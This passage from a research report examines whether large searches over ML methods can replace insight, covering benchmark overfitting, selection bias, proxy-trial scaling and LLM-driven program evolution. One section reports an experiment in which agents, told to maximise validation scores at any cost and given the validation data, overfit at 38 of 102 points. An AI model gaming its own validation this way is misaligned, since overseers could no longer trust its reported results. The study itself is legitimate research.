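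The problem persists with modern methods. Bertran and colleagues cite Cawley and Talbot's 2010 argument that overfitting during model selection can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. Bertran and colleagues also describe a 2025 reanalysis of hyperparameter searches, in which Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting by the search was common but usually mild. In some cases it was bad enough that the chosen settings did worse on new data than simple defaults.

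### What happened to the most reused test sets

Researchers tuned models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for most of a decade. If adaptive reuse were as harmful in practice as in the worst case, these standard benchmarks should have become unreliable years ago. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

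Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Severe overfitting to the old test images could also produce drops this large, but then the later, more heavily tuned models should have lost most of their advantage on the new images. Instead, models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin.

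Roelofs and colleagues looked at over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard and can resubmit in response, but Kaggle picks the winners using separate data. The public and final results mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

One reason is that real models make similar mistakes. The 5.6-point bias above was calculated assuming independent errors. With independent errors, if two classifiers each had 70% accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of images. If any two differed in this way on only 10% of images, they would share most of their luck, and the winner's bias would fall to about 2.7 points. Mania and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in 2019.

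Having many possible answers also helps. In the coin-tossing experiment, reversing a wrong answer always produced the right one, but ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so ruling out one label leaves 999 others. And unlike adversaries, researchers mostly try things they have independent reasons to think will work, and use the scores to choose among them.

That last explanation relates to this report's definition of insight. A searcher who starts with good guesses needs little information from the selection set, and so has little chance to overfit to it. Bertran and colleagues tested a version of this with agents, which are language models that can write and run code. An "explorer" agent tried to improve a model for up to several hundred iterations and could see validation scores. Another agent compressed the resulting strategy into a very short message. A "reproducer" then had to rebuild the model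 from the message and the training data, without the explorer's code or any validation data.

Across eight datasets, the explorer's validation results stayed close to its results on hidden data. With a message of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved. The one-bit Ladder worked about as well as full scores, so the agents apparently used little of the information in precise scores.

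The researchers then told agents to maximise validation performance whatever the consequences and gave them direct access to the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels that rewarded memorising. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. In all 38 cases, the reproducer failed to recover the advantage from a short message.

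This is good evidence that current agents needn't overfit much when their validation sets contain 5,000 to 50,000 examples and they make a few hundred attempts. It's less clear that short descriptions explain why. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the union bound for a 32-token message allows a gap of about 20 points. That is far larger than the gaps Bertran and colleagues observed, and they acknowledge that the bound is loose. A message can also be short because the language model has already learned what works on CIFAR-10 from years of published results, some of which may depend on the same images. An unfamiliar method would take more words to explain, and a search over random programs can't draw on such shared knowledge.

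### Research agents on MLE-bench

Results on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions, are more worrying. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents for 24 hours each on 22 of its competitions. The agents repeatedly rewrote their code, scored each version on validation data and submitted the best. For AIDE, the leading agent at the time, the validation score kept improving throughout, while the test score levelled off and fell slightly.

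Toledo and colleagues then found that if the agents had picked their final submissions by test score, the share of attempts that earned a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search strategy. For the two more exploratory strategies, this would have closed the whole gap to an agent that used test scores throughout, because the agents had already found better solutions but had not submitted them.

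The 9 to 13 points probably overstate the loss, because the comparison has its own selection bias. Choosing a solution by its test score partly selects for luck on the test data, so no real procedure could recover the whole gap.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team at Meta, suggests that most of the trouble came from careless scoring. The earlier agents scored their own work and could split the data differently each time, so a mediocre solution could win with an easy split. Some agents had bugs that produced perfect validation scores. In the new system, the researchers split the data once, hid the validation labels and scored every solution outside the agent's control. They also reserved a separate portion of the data for choosing the final submission.

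The researchers measured performance by the percentile at which a submission would have placed among the human competitors. With the new scoring, the average submission rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without it, the average barely changed, from about the 57th percentile to about the 56th. Choosing the final submission using the reserved data rather than the search data made little difference, which is strong evidence that the agents weren't memorising the search data. The submissions the system chose still placed about 4 percentile points below the best it had found. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that true overfitting could still appear when agents have more compute.

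### Thirty questions and twenty-seven variants

Selection bias is much harder to avoid when the test is small. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines automated searches for "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to solve a problem. The researchers scored each candidate on the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and tested the winners on the 2025 questions. They ran each scaffold three times, which gave about 90 answers per scaffold.

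Every automated search lost more than 10 points from validation to test, as did random sampling from a language model. Picking the best of 50 scores creates a bias however the candidates are generated. But some of the drop must have another cause, probably that the 2025 questions were harder. A hand-written scaffold that samples several answers to the same question from the model and takes the most common one also fell by about 5 points, even though nobody had selected it for its score.

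That leaves at least 5 points, roughly what the formula predicts. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take about 60 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three runs. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points too high. When the researchers re-scored the winners ten times on the validation questions, the scores fell and the advantage of one search method over another disappeared. All the searches chose scaffolds that did worse on the test than the simple majority vote.

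Re-scoring only the top fifth of candidates took less compute than scoring everything more often. With this re-scoring and a ranking rule that favours consistent performers, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer majority vote. The same approach works in the earlier example with 10,000 classifiers. Scoring all of them on 1,000 images and the best 100 on another 100,000 takes a fiftieth as many predictions as scoring all of them on 100,000, and still finds a real lead of roughly 3.6 points instead of 3.8.

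Re-scoring can't make up for having too few problems. Running a scaffold a hundred times on the same 30 problems gives a precise estimate of its average score on those problems, but little evidence that it would do as well on 30 others.

Companies can create selection bias without any automated search. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test several versions privately and publish only their preferred one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release.

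To see how much luck this could add, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If 27 equally good models had the same margin at the 95% level, the top scorer would look about 20 points better than it was. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but part of that gap could reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

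They also found a problem that more votes wouldn't solve. Training a model on data from the Arena raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit elsewhere. The gain was real, but the test measured something narrower than general ability. Even when a selection set is large enough to remove luck, a search will find whatever scores best on that set, including methods that are good at nothing else.

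### What no method can learn from the data

Besides the difficulty of choosing between methods, there is a limit that would remain even if the searcher could see every method's true accuracy. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from patients' records whether they have a disease, and that among patients with any given record, 80% have the more likely outcome. The best possible rule predicts the more likely outcome for each record and is right 80% of the time, because nothing in the record distinguishes the other 20% of patients.

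The remaining 20% is the irreducible error. In general, if P(y | x) is the probability of answer y given the input x, no classifier can have an error rate below

1 − E[ max over y of P(y | x) ],

where E averages over the inputs. A search over methods can't lower this, whatever its budget, though it can appear to. Score 10,000 methods with a true accuracy of 78% on 1,000 patients, and the luckiest will seem to get about 83% right, above the ceiling of 80%.

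Finite training data adds another loss. Even the ideal learning method has to estimate those probabilities from the patients it has seen. If a rare combination of symptoms appears in three records, two with the disease and one without, the data fit many different true rates. A method with better assumptions will make a better guess, for instance by learning from patients with similar symptoms. A search over methods can help find such assumptions, and the gains can be large, but it can't provide the information that records from more patients would add.

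The irreducible error depends on what the inputs contain, so adding a new blood test could lower it, but no new algorithm would. Deciding what to measure is also a kind of insight, and a search that only tries different methods on existing records can't find it.

### Where compute can buy more data

For some problems, people can compute new examples, so an advocate of brute force can reasonably reply that limits based on 1,000 images or 30 questions don't matter there.

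Board games are the clearest case where more compute can produce more data. The rules of Go determine exactly who won, and a program can play itself as often as its compute allows, which supplies both training data and scores. Noise in the scores falls with the square root of the number of games, so a hundred times the compute reduces it to a tenth. Self-play measures strength only against the opponents it has produced, but this problem is manageable for a game with fixed rules.

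Formal checkers remove the noise. A computer can verify every step of a proof, or check that a proposed arrangement of circles fits inside a square, as in some of Gideoni and colleagues' other experiments. Trying a trillion candidates doesn't make a false proof more likely to pass, unless the checker has a bug. In machine learning, this helps when the goal is to do the same computation faster, because someone can check that the result hasn't changed. It doesn't help determine whether a learning method will work on future photographs, because nobody can prove that from the code.

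Simulators can generate unlimited experience, but more experience doesn't reduce the simulator's errors, and a search that rewards high scores will tend to find and exploit them. The number of different environments can also limit what the trials show. DiscoRL's agents could play an unlimited number of times, but only in 103 games. For a rule that is supposed to work on any game, the relevant sample size is closer to 103 than to the number of moves played.

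Very large text collections loosen both limits for language models. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3, then ten million independent held-out tokens measure its average to within about 0.001. With that precision, the luckiest of a trillion equally good candidates would gain only about 0.007 by luck, though the true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring words are related. Training on trillions of tokens also greatly reduces what the data leave undetermined. Some uncertainty about the next word always remains, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

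Finite data does little to stop a large search from identifying the best method for games, proofs, program speed or the prediction of ordinary text. It matters much more for rare diseases, economic policy and outcomes that take years to observe, where more computing can't produce more trustworthy examples. It also matters for many abilities that developers want from language models, such as mathematics and research, because they judge these abilities on a few dozen or a few hundred difficult problems.

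Even unlimited test data doesn't remove the noise from random starting points. If runs of the same method vary by 0.2 points, a search for a 0.1-point improvement among 10,000 candidates would need about 60 runs of each candidate before the real improvement stood out from the luckiest ordinary one. Re-testing only the leaders greatly reduces the total number of runs. But every extra run is another full trial, so researchers who want to detect small gains have a strong reason to keep each trial small.

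## Whether small trials predict large training runs

Small trials let a search test more candidates, but they help only if a method that does well in a small model also does well in a large one. Developers of the largest models have little choice but to rely on small trials. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, so developers make design decisions at a size where they can train only once. Testing 10,000 methods side by side at that size would take hundreds of millions of processors and, at $500 million a run, would cost $5 trillion.

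### Ten large trials or ten thousand small ones

Suppose a team has enough research compute for ten full-size training runs. It can test ten candidates at full size, or 10,000 in proxy trials that each use a thousandth as much compute. If the candidates' true gains at full size follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above it.

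But the team that runs 10,000 small trials only sees the small results. If these have a correlation of ρ with the full-size gains, the small-scale winner's expected gain at full size is

ρ × 3.85.

This exceeds 1.54 when ρ is above 0.40. The same calculation works for other trial sizes.

| Size of each trial | Trials | Expected best, if the trials were perfect | Correlation needed to match ten full-size trials |
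|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 1.54 | |
| 1/10 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.61 |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.47 |
| 1/1,000 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.40 |
| 1/10,000 | 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.35 |

Shrinking the trials from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of full size raises the expected best trial result by only 14%, so it helps only if the correlation between trial and full-size results falls by less than 12%.

The team can also split its budget by running 5,000 small trials and then testing the top five candidates at full size. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain is about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for small trials alone and 1.5 for full-size trials alone. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the split budget does slightly better than ten full-size trials, so small trials that predict poorly can still be useful for choosing what to test at full size.

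Two recent measurements are well above 0.4. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares how small and large language models rank different choices of training data, using over 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates for the small models, and rose above 0.92 with much lower ones. By the formula above, a search with 10,000 candidates would need about fifty times as many to get the same improvement from extra trials, so knowing how to run the small trials saved the compute those extra trials would have used.

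*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings of settings on models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. But it compares only five settings, and a random ordering would agree at least that well 5 times in 120. Some high learning rates that worked well on the small model caused the large one to overfit.

A high correlation between small trials and large training runs can be misleading. If half the candidates fail at every size, the correlation will be high even if small trials can't rank the other half. Once a search has discarded the failures, it still needs to rank the rest. A large search also picks the candidate with the best score out of many, and that candidate may have won because of something that helps only small models.

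### Methods that change places

A scale-dependent improvement is a change of method whose benefit grows, shrinks or reverses as models and training runs get larger. Suppose methods A and B can both approach the same minimum loss, and only the excess above that minimum depends on compute. Method B starts with 20% more excess loss than method A, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts B's excess by 25% and A's by 20%.

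| Compute, relative to the smallest trial | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | Compute A needs to match B, relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.675 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.380 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.262 | 0.214 | 8.3 |

The last column is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A. The curves cross at about 670 times the size of the smallest trial. In a run a million times larger than that trial, A would need 8.3 times as much compute to match B, but a search that uses only the smallest trials will reject B. Repeating those trials would only make the searcher more confident in the wrong choice.

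A method that helps in small trials can also hurt in large runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that removing low-quality training text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If this is right, a search that relies on small trials would keep the filter even though a large enough run would do better without it.

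### How much past progress depended on scale

The case for brute force depends heavily on how common such improvements have been. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by training models with old and new methods.

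Researchers first tested a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the gains from the separate tests suggested that four modern components would together cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but they cut it by a factor of only 1.33. A search that tests improvements separately and combines their measured gains could overestimate its progress in the same way.

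The team then compared the Transformer with the older LSTM at a range of sizes, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve of the form

excess loss = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's excess loss fell faster. To reach a modest loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. From the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

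Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the curves imply that replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold reduction. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction is 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that became more effective as training compute grew.

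The extrapolation is the weakest part of this estimate. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors and stopped several orders of magnitude below 10^22 FLOP. Varying the measured gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI also objects that scale dependence could change with scale, and thinks better training data explains much of the progress. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since far fewer people have worked out how to scale it.

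Small trials would have found one of the two big changes but missed the other. The Transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM in these tiny models. Their fitted curves would meet at roughly 10^13 FLOP, well below the range Gundlach and colleagues used for the fit. A search with small trials would therefore have picked the Transformer, while greatly underestimating it.

The best way to divide compute between model size and data is much harder to predict from small trials. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow together, and trained Chinchilla to show it. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, the two rules differ in efficiency by only about 1% at 10^19 FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Later researchers attributed Kaplan's mistake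 partly to the small size of the experiments.

Josephson (2025) gives a less quantitative version of the argument in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI. His team at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The improvements they classed as independent of scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. But they experimented at only one size and relied on earlier papers to decide which improvements depended on scale, so their evidence of scale dependence is weaker than that of Gundlach and colleagues.

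Multi-query attention, one of their examples, also shows why the choice of score matters. It reduces the memory a language model needs while generating text, but it had almost no effect on training efficiency in their test. Its value wasn't obvious when it appeared in 2019 because small models rarely ran out of memory. A search that scored methods by training loss would have missed it at any model size, but an engineer could have calculated the memory saving for a large model without training anything.

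Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of top-end processors at a leading company. If so, the company's trials may be large enough to reveal improvements that a university would miss, but it can run far fewer of them than it could with tiny models.

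### Speedups that shrink

Many improvements don't work outside the experiments that introduced them. In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google implemented dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve the Transformer, and many of those that did were minor changes or came from people who used the same codebase. Most of the changes failed to carry over even without a large increase in model size.

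In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested how hyperparameter settings and model size affect comparisons between optimizers. Developers of new optimizers had often claimed that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that some had compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

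"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compared ten alternative optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, the researchers varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly helped, and repeated this until no change improved the result. They used these results to predict good settings for the largest model. They measured each speedup by calculating how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

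No alternative to AdamW was more than 1.4 times as fast. Muon and SOAP, two of the best, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Lion, the optimizer that Google's automated search found, was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size.

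The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon did best when the models trained on up to four times the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends, but SOAP and another optimizer overtook it at eight times. Rankings changed within runs too, as the learning rate fell towards the end, so successive halving could eliminate the eventual winner.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

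A method can look worse at a larger size because its settings are wrong for that size. When a layer gets wider, each of its outputs is a sum of more terms, so updating every parameter by the same amount as before can change the output much more. A parameterization called μP adjusts each layer's learning rate to its dimensions, so one training step changes the output by a similar amount at any width. With Adam, a hidden layer four times as wide gets a quarter of the learning rate. A researcher can then tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one.

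Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out such rules for Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used the rules to scale its settings for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times, close to the figure Wen and colleagues found.

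This makes it plausible that poor settings caused much of the decline in Wen and colleagues' experiments. They had adjusted only Muon's learning rate for model size, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, needed adjusting too. Wen and colleagues also fully checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. But the two teams also used different data and batch sizes, and neither trained a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

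Larger runs since then have not shown the reversal that Wen and colleagues predicted. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a variant of Muon that kept a 20 to 30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, with about the amount of data that the Chinchilla rule recommends, its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon also beat AdamW on a 72-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Neither result is a clean test of the prediction, because the first used a modified optimizer and hand-picked settings, and the second used twice AdamW's batch size for Muon.

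A new method can keep a small advantage over a carefully tuned baseline, and that advantage can grow with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a way of adjusting Muon's weight decay and finds that about 90% of its apparent advantage disappears in small models when the standard version is tuned equally carefully. The remaining advantage grows from 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active parameters rises eightfold. A search with small trials would probably miss this change if it tuned the standard version well, and overrate it otherwise.

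Rules like μP therefore make small trials more reliable, but people have to derive them for each kind of method. Qiu and colleagues found that their first rules didn't keep the best learning rate steady across model sizes for some optimizers, so they had to find the cause and change the optimizers slightly. Unfamiliar learning algorithms produced by a search would have no such rules at first. Someone would have to derive them, or the search would have to tune each promising candidate at several sizes.

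### Predicting the large run from several small ones

A researcher can test a candidate at several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger sizes, rather than trust a ranking at one size. In the example of methods A and B, B's disadvantage shrinks from 20% to 12.5% to about 5% over the first three sizes. A good fit would predict the point where B overtakes A before anyone trained a large model.

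Testing each candidate at extra sizes means the same budget covers fewer candidates, though. If the team from the first example tests each one at a thousandth, a three-hundredth and a hundredth of full size, it can test about 700 candidates instead of 10,000. The expected best result falls from 3.85 to 3.14 standard deviations above the mean, so fitting the curves is worthwhile only if it raises the correlation by almost a quarter.

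Extrapolation also magnifies measurement errors. If each loss measurement for A and B has a 1% error, and the three sizes are ten times apart, the predicted difference at a million times the smallest size has an error of about 5%. Method A needs about 1.7 times the compute to cut its excess loss by 5%, which is a larger factor than most of the optimizers above save. If 700 equally good candidates were compared with A this way, the luckiest would appear about 16% better than it was, nearly as much as B's real advantage.

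In practice, researchers have predicted losses quite accurately. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. *Skaling* (2026) fits several formulas to low-compute runs and tests them on 112 runs with much more compute. The best formula had an average error of 0.6%, and the standard Chinchilla formula had an average error of about 2.3%. But Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that ratio, even the best formula's error is equivalent to about 12% of compute. Some of this error would cancel out in a comparison between two methods if the formula is wrong about both in the same direction.

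Small trials can accurately predict a large run's loss but still mispredict which method will work best. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses a curve fitted to shorter runs to choose settings for a run with about 13 times as much data per parameter. The curve predicted the losses to within about 1%, but the learning rate that worked best was 3.6 times the predicted one. Runs with lower learning rates were ahead for much of training and fell behind only after the final decay.

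A small trial could predict a large run's training loss perfectly and still mislead a developer who wants a model that performs well after fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular use. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models with the optimizers Muon and AdamW and then fine-tuned them. Muon did better when the models had first trained on little data, but AdamW overtook it when they had trained on enough. The reversal came at a lower ratio of data to parameters in larger models.

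Some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, and no curve fitted below that size can show which method improves them. König and colleagues add that only larger runs can show whether proxy trials are reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that small experiments, used with care, are already useful for research on models but not yet for research on training data. Its conclusion about data is more pessimistic than the correlations above 0.92 for data choices suggest, but those correlations come from a limited set of models, and a developer may be interested in much larger ones.

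### Promoting candidates in stages

Because small trials aren't completely reliable and large ones are scarce, developers test candidates in stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of model sizes used in training a language model. The developers tested every proposed change at several sizes to see how its efficiency changed with compute. From time to time, they combined many promising changes and trained the next larger model. If that model performed as predicted, it became the new standard for comparison.

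Training models with the changes combined reveals interactions that separate tests miss. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, such interactions reduced a predicted 3.55-fold gain to 1.33-fold. The Beam team also restricted the small models' data to reflect shortages in the final run. Otherwise, a small model might do well by training on fresh text from a source that the full-size run would have to repeat.

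The ladder handles the problem of a single misleading proxy well, but it can't recover a method that looks bad at every size the team has the budget to test. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company can discover that before the final run, but only by using large trials on ideas that fail. The top stages have room for only a few candidates, however many start at the bottom, so choosing which to promote depends on good predictions or good judgment.

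### Methods that need no large training run

Some improvements don't need small trials, because a computer can score them at full size without training a model. Kernels, the low-level programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip, are one example. A kernel's speed depends on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the values the model has learned. A search can therefore time thousands of kernels on full-size matrices of random numbers and check that their answers are correct.

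The same is true of rules for using a finished model, such as how many answers to generate and how to choose between them. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the model has 500 billion parameters, a test on 10 million tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP. With the compute of one 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run, a developer could test about 50 million such rules on the actual model, although there might not be enough test problems to distinguish them.

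Brute force is much more promising for these problems, but they are a narrow part of machine learning. If an operation takes 20% of the training time, even an infinitely fast kernel for it would make training only 1.25 times as fast. Faster kernels also don't change what the model learns from its data.

Timing at full size is still useful for methods that do need training, because a method can learn more per step but take longer over each step. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon needed fewer steps than AdamW on image-generating models of 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but that its extra computation partly or fully cancelled the time saved. Developers could measure that overhead in a few steps on the large model, even if they had to wait for the full run to compare final losses.

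### Cheaper compute and a growing target

As compute gets cheaper, so do trials of a fixed size. The compute for ten runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each could train GPT-3 about 16,000 times, so a company with that much compute could try thousands of methods at the size of GPT-3. But it wants to know which methods will work in its next model, which takes more than a thousand times as much compute to train.

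If the price of compute falls tenfold and a company makes its largest run ten times bigger, a research budget that used to cover ten full-size trials still covers ten. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Research compute would have to grow faster than that for companies to run more full-size trials.

The company could keep its proxy trials at their old size and run ten times as many, or make them ten times larger and run the same number as before. With the first option, each trial would be a ten-thousandth of full size instead of a thousandth, and the extra trials would help only if the correlation fell by less than 12%.

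Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements are easier to find in larger experiments because their benefits are greater there. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by now, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. A company with more compute could therefore make more discoveries without testing more candidates. Cheap compute makes this possible, but the benefit comes from the size of each trial, whereas brute force relies on the number of trials. Somebody also has to think of the Transformer, or include it in the search space, before a larger trial can reveal its advantage.

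Future progress may also depend less on large runs than past scale-dependent improvements suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that work well at a fixed scale.

A fixed target would be better for brute force, because the number of full-size trials could rise as hardware improved. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in ordinary computers that Shulman and Bostrom reported, a constant research budget that covers ten such trials today would cover a hundred in just under seven years. The expected best result would rise from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The team in the first example could already exceed 2.51 by splitting its budget between 5,000 small trials and five large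 ones, if the correlation was at least 0.5.

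## Language models as the source of candidate methods

A search can only find a method that is among its candidates, however large its trials are. Most of the searches described so far generated candidates at random or by randomly changing earlier ones. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write candidates as computer programs. These models are trained on much of what people have published about algorithms, so a far larger share of their candidates is worth trying.

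### How the loop works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. A person first supplies a description of the problem, a working program with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
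2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, together with the problem description and any hints from the user.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the parent program.
4. The system applies the change and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

Many of these cycles run at once. To save compute, the user can set easy tests that a program has to pass before it gets the harder ones. AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that made most of the proposals and a stronger one that occasionally made better proposals.

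This is an evolutionary search like AutoML-Zero's, except that a language model makes the mutations. AutoML-Zero changed one line or rewrote a block at random. A language model can add a new setting in one place and the code that uses it in another, so it can propose two changes at once that only help together.

### Fewer proposals at a higher price

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early success for this approach. It improved on known results for a problem about large sets of points with no three in a line, and found new rules for packing items into bins. It evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of proposals. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, even though it can evolve hundreds of lines.

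The 1/q rule still applies, with q now the chance that the model's next program is good enough. Going from FunSearch's millions of proposals to AlphaEvolve's thousands corresponds to raising q about a thousandfold, or 10 bits. A compute budget growing fivefold a year would take a little over four years to provide the same gain. The comparison is rough because the two systems worked mostly on different problems. AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models, so the models' knowledge probably accounts for some of the 10 bits. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, so AlphaEvolve's richer prompts probably mattered too.

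A search that needs fewer proposals can run each trial for longer, which matters when every trial is a training run. FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours on each program.

ShinkaEvolve, released by Sakana AI in 2025, tries to reduce the number of proposals further. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and sends more requests to the language models that have been giving useful answers. It found a slightly better way to pack 26 circles into a square than AlphaEvolve had, using about 150 proposals and $12.

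But a proposal from a language model costs much more than a random program. The expected cost of a search is

(cost of a proposal + cost of a trial) / q.

In later tests, ShinkaEvolve produced programs for 2.5 to 4 cents each. At typical cloud prices, the same money would pay for roughly an hour on one processor core, in which AutoML-Zero could try up to 36 million programs. When trials take so little compute, a language model would have to raise the density of good programs by about 25 bits to be worth using. AutoML-Zero's simplest target, a good program for linear regression, had a rarity of only 23 bits, so random search could find one for less than the price of a single ShinkaEvolve program.

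The balance changes when trials are expensive. If testing a method costs $1,000 in compute, the 4 cents spent proposing it hardly matter, and a model that doubles the density halves the cost of the whole search.

### What AlphaEvolve improved

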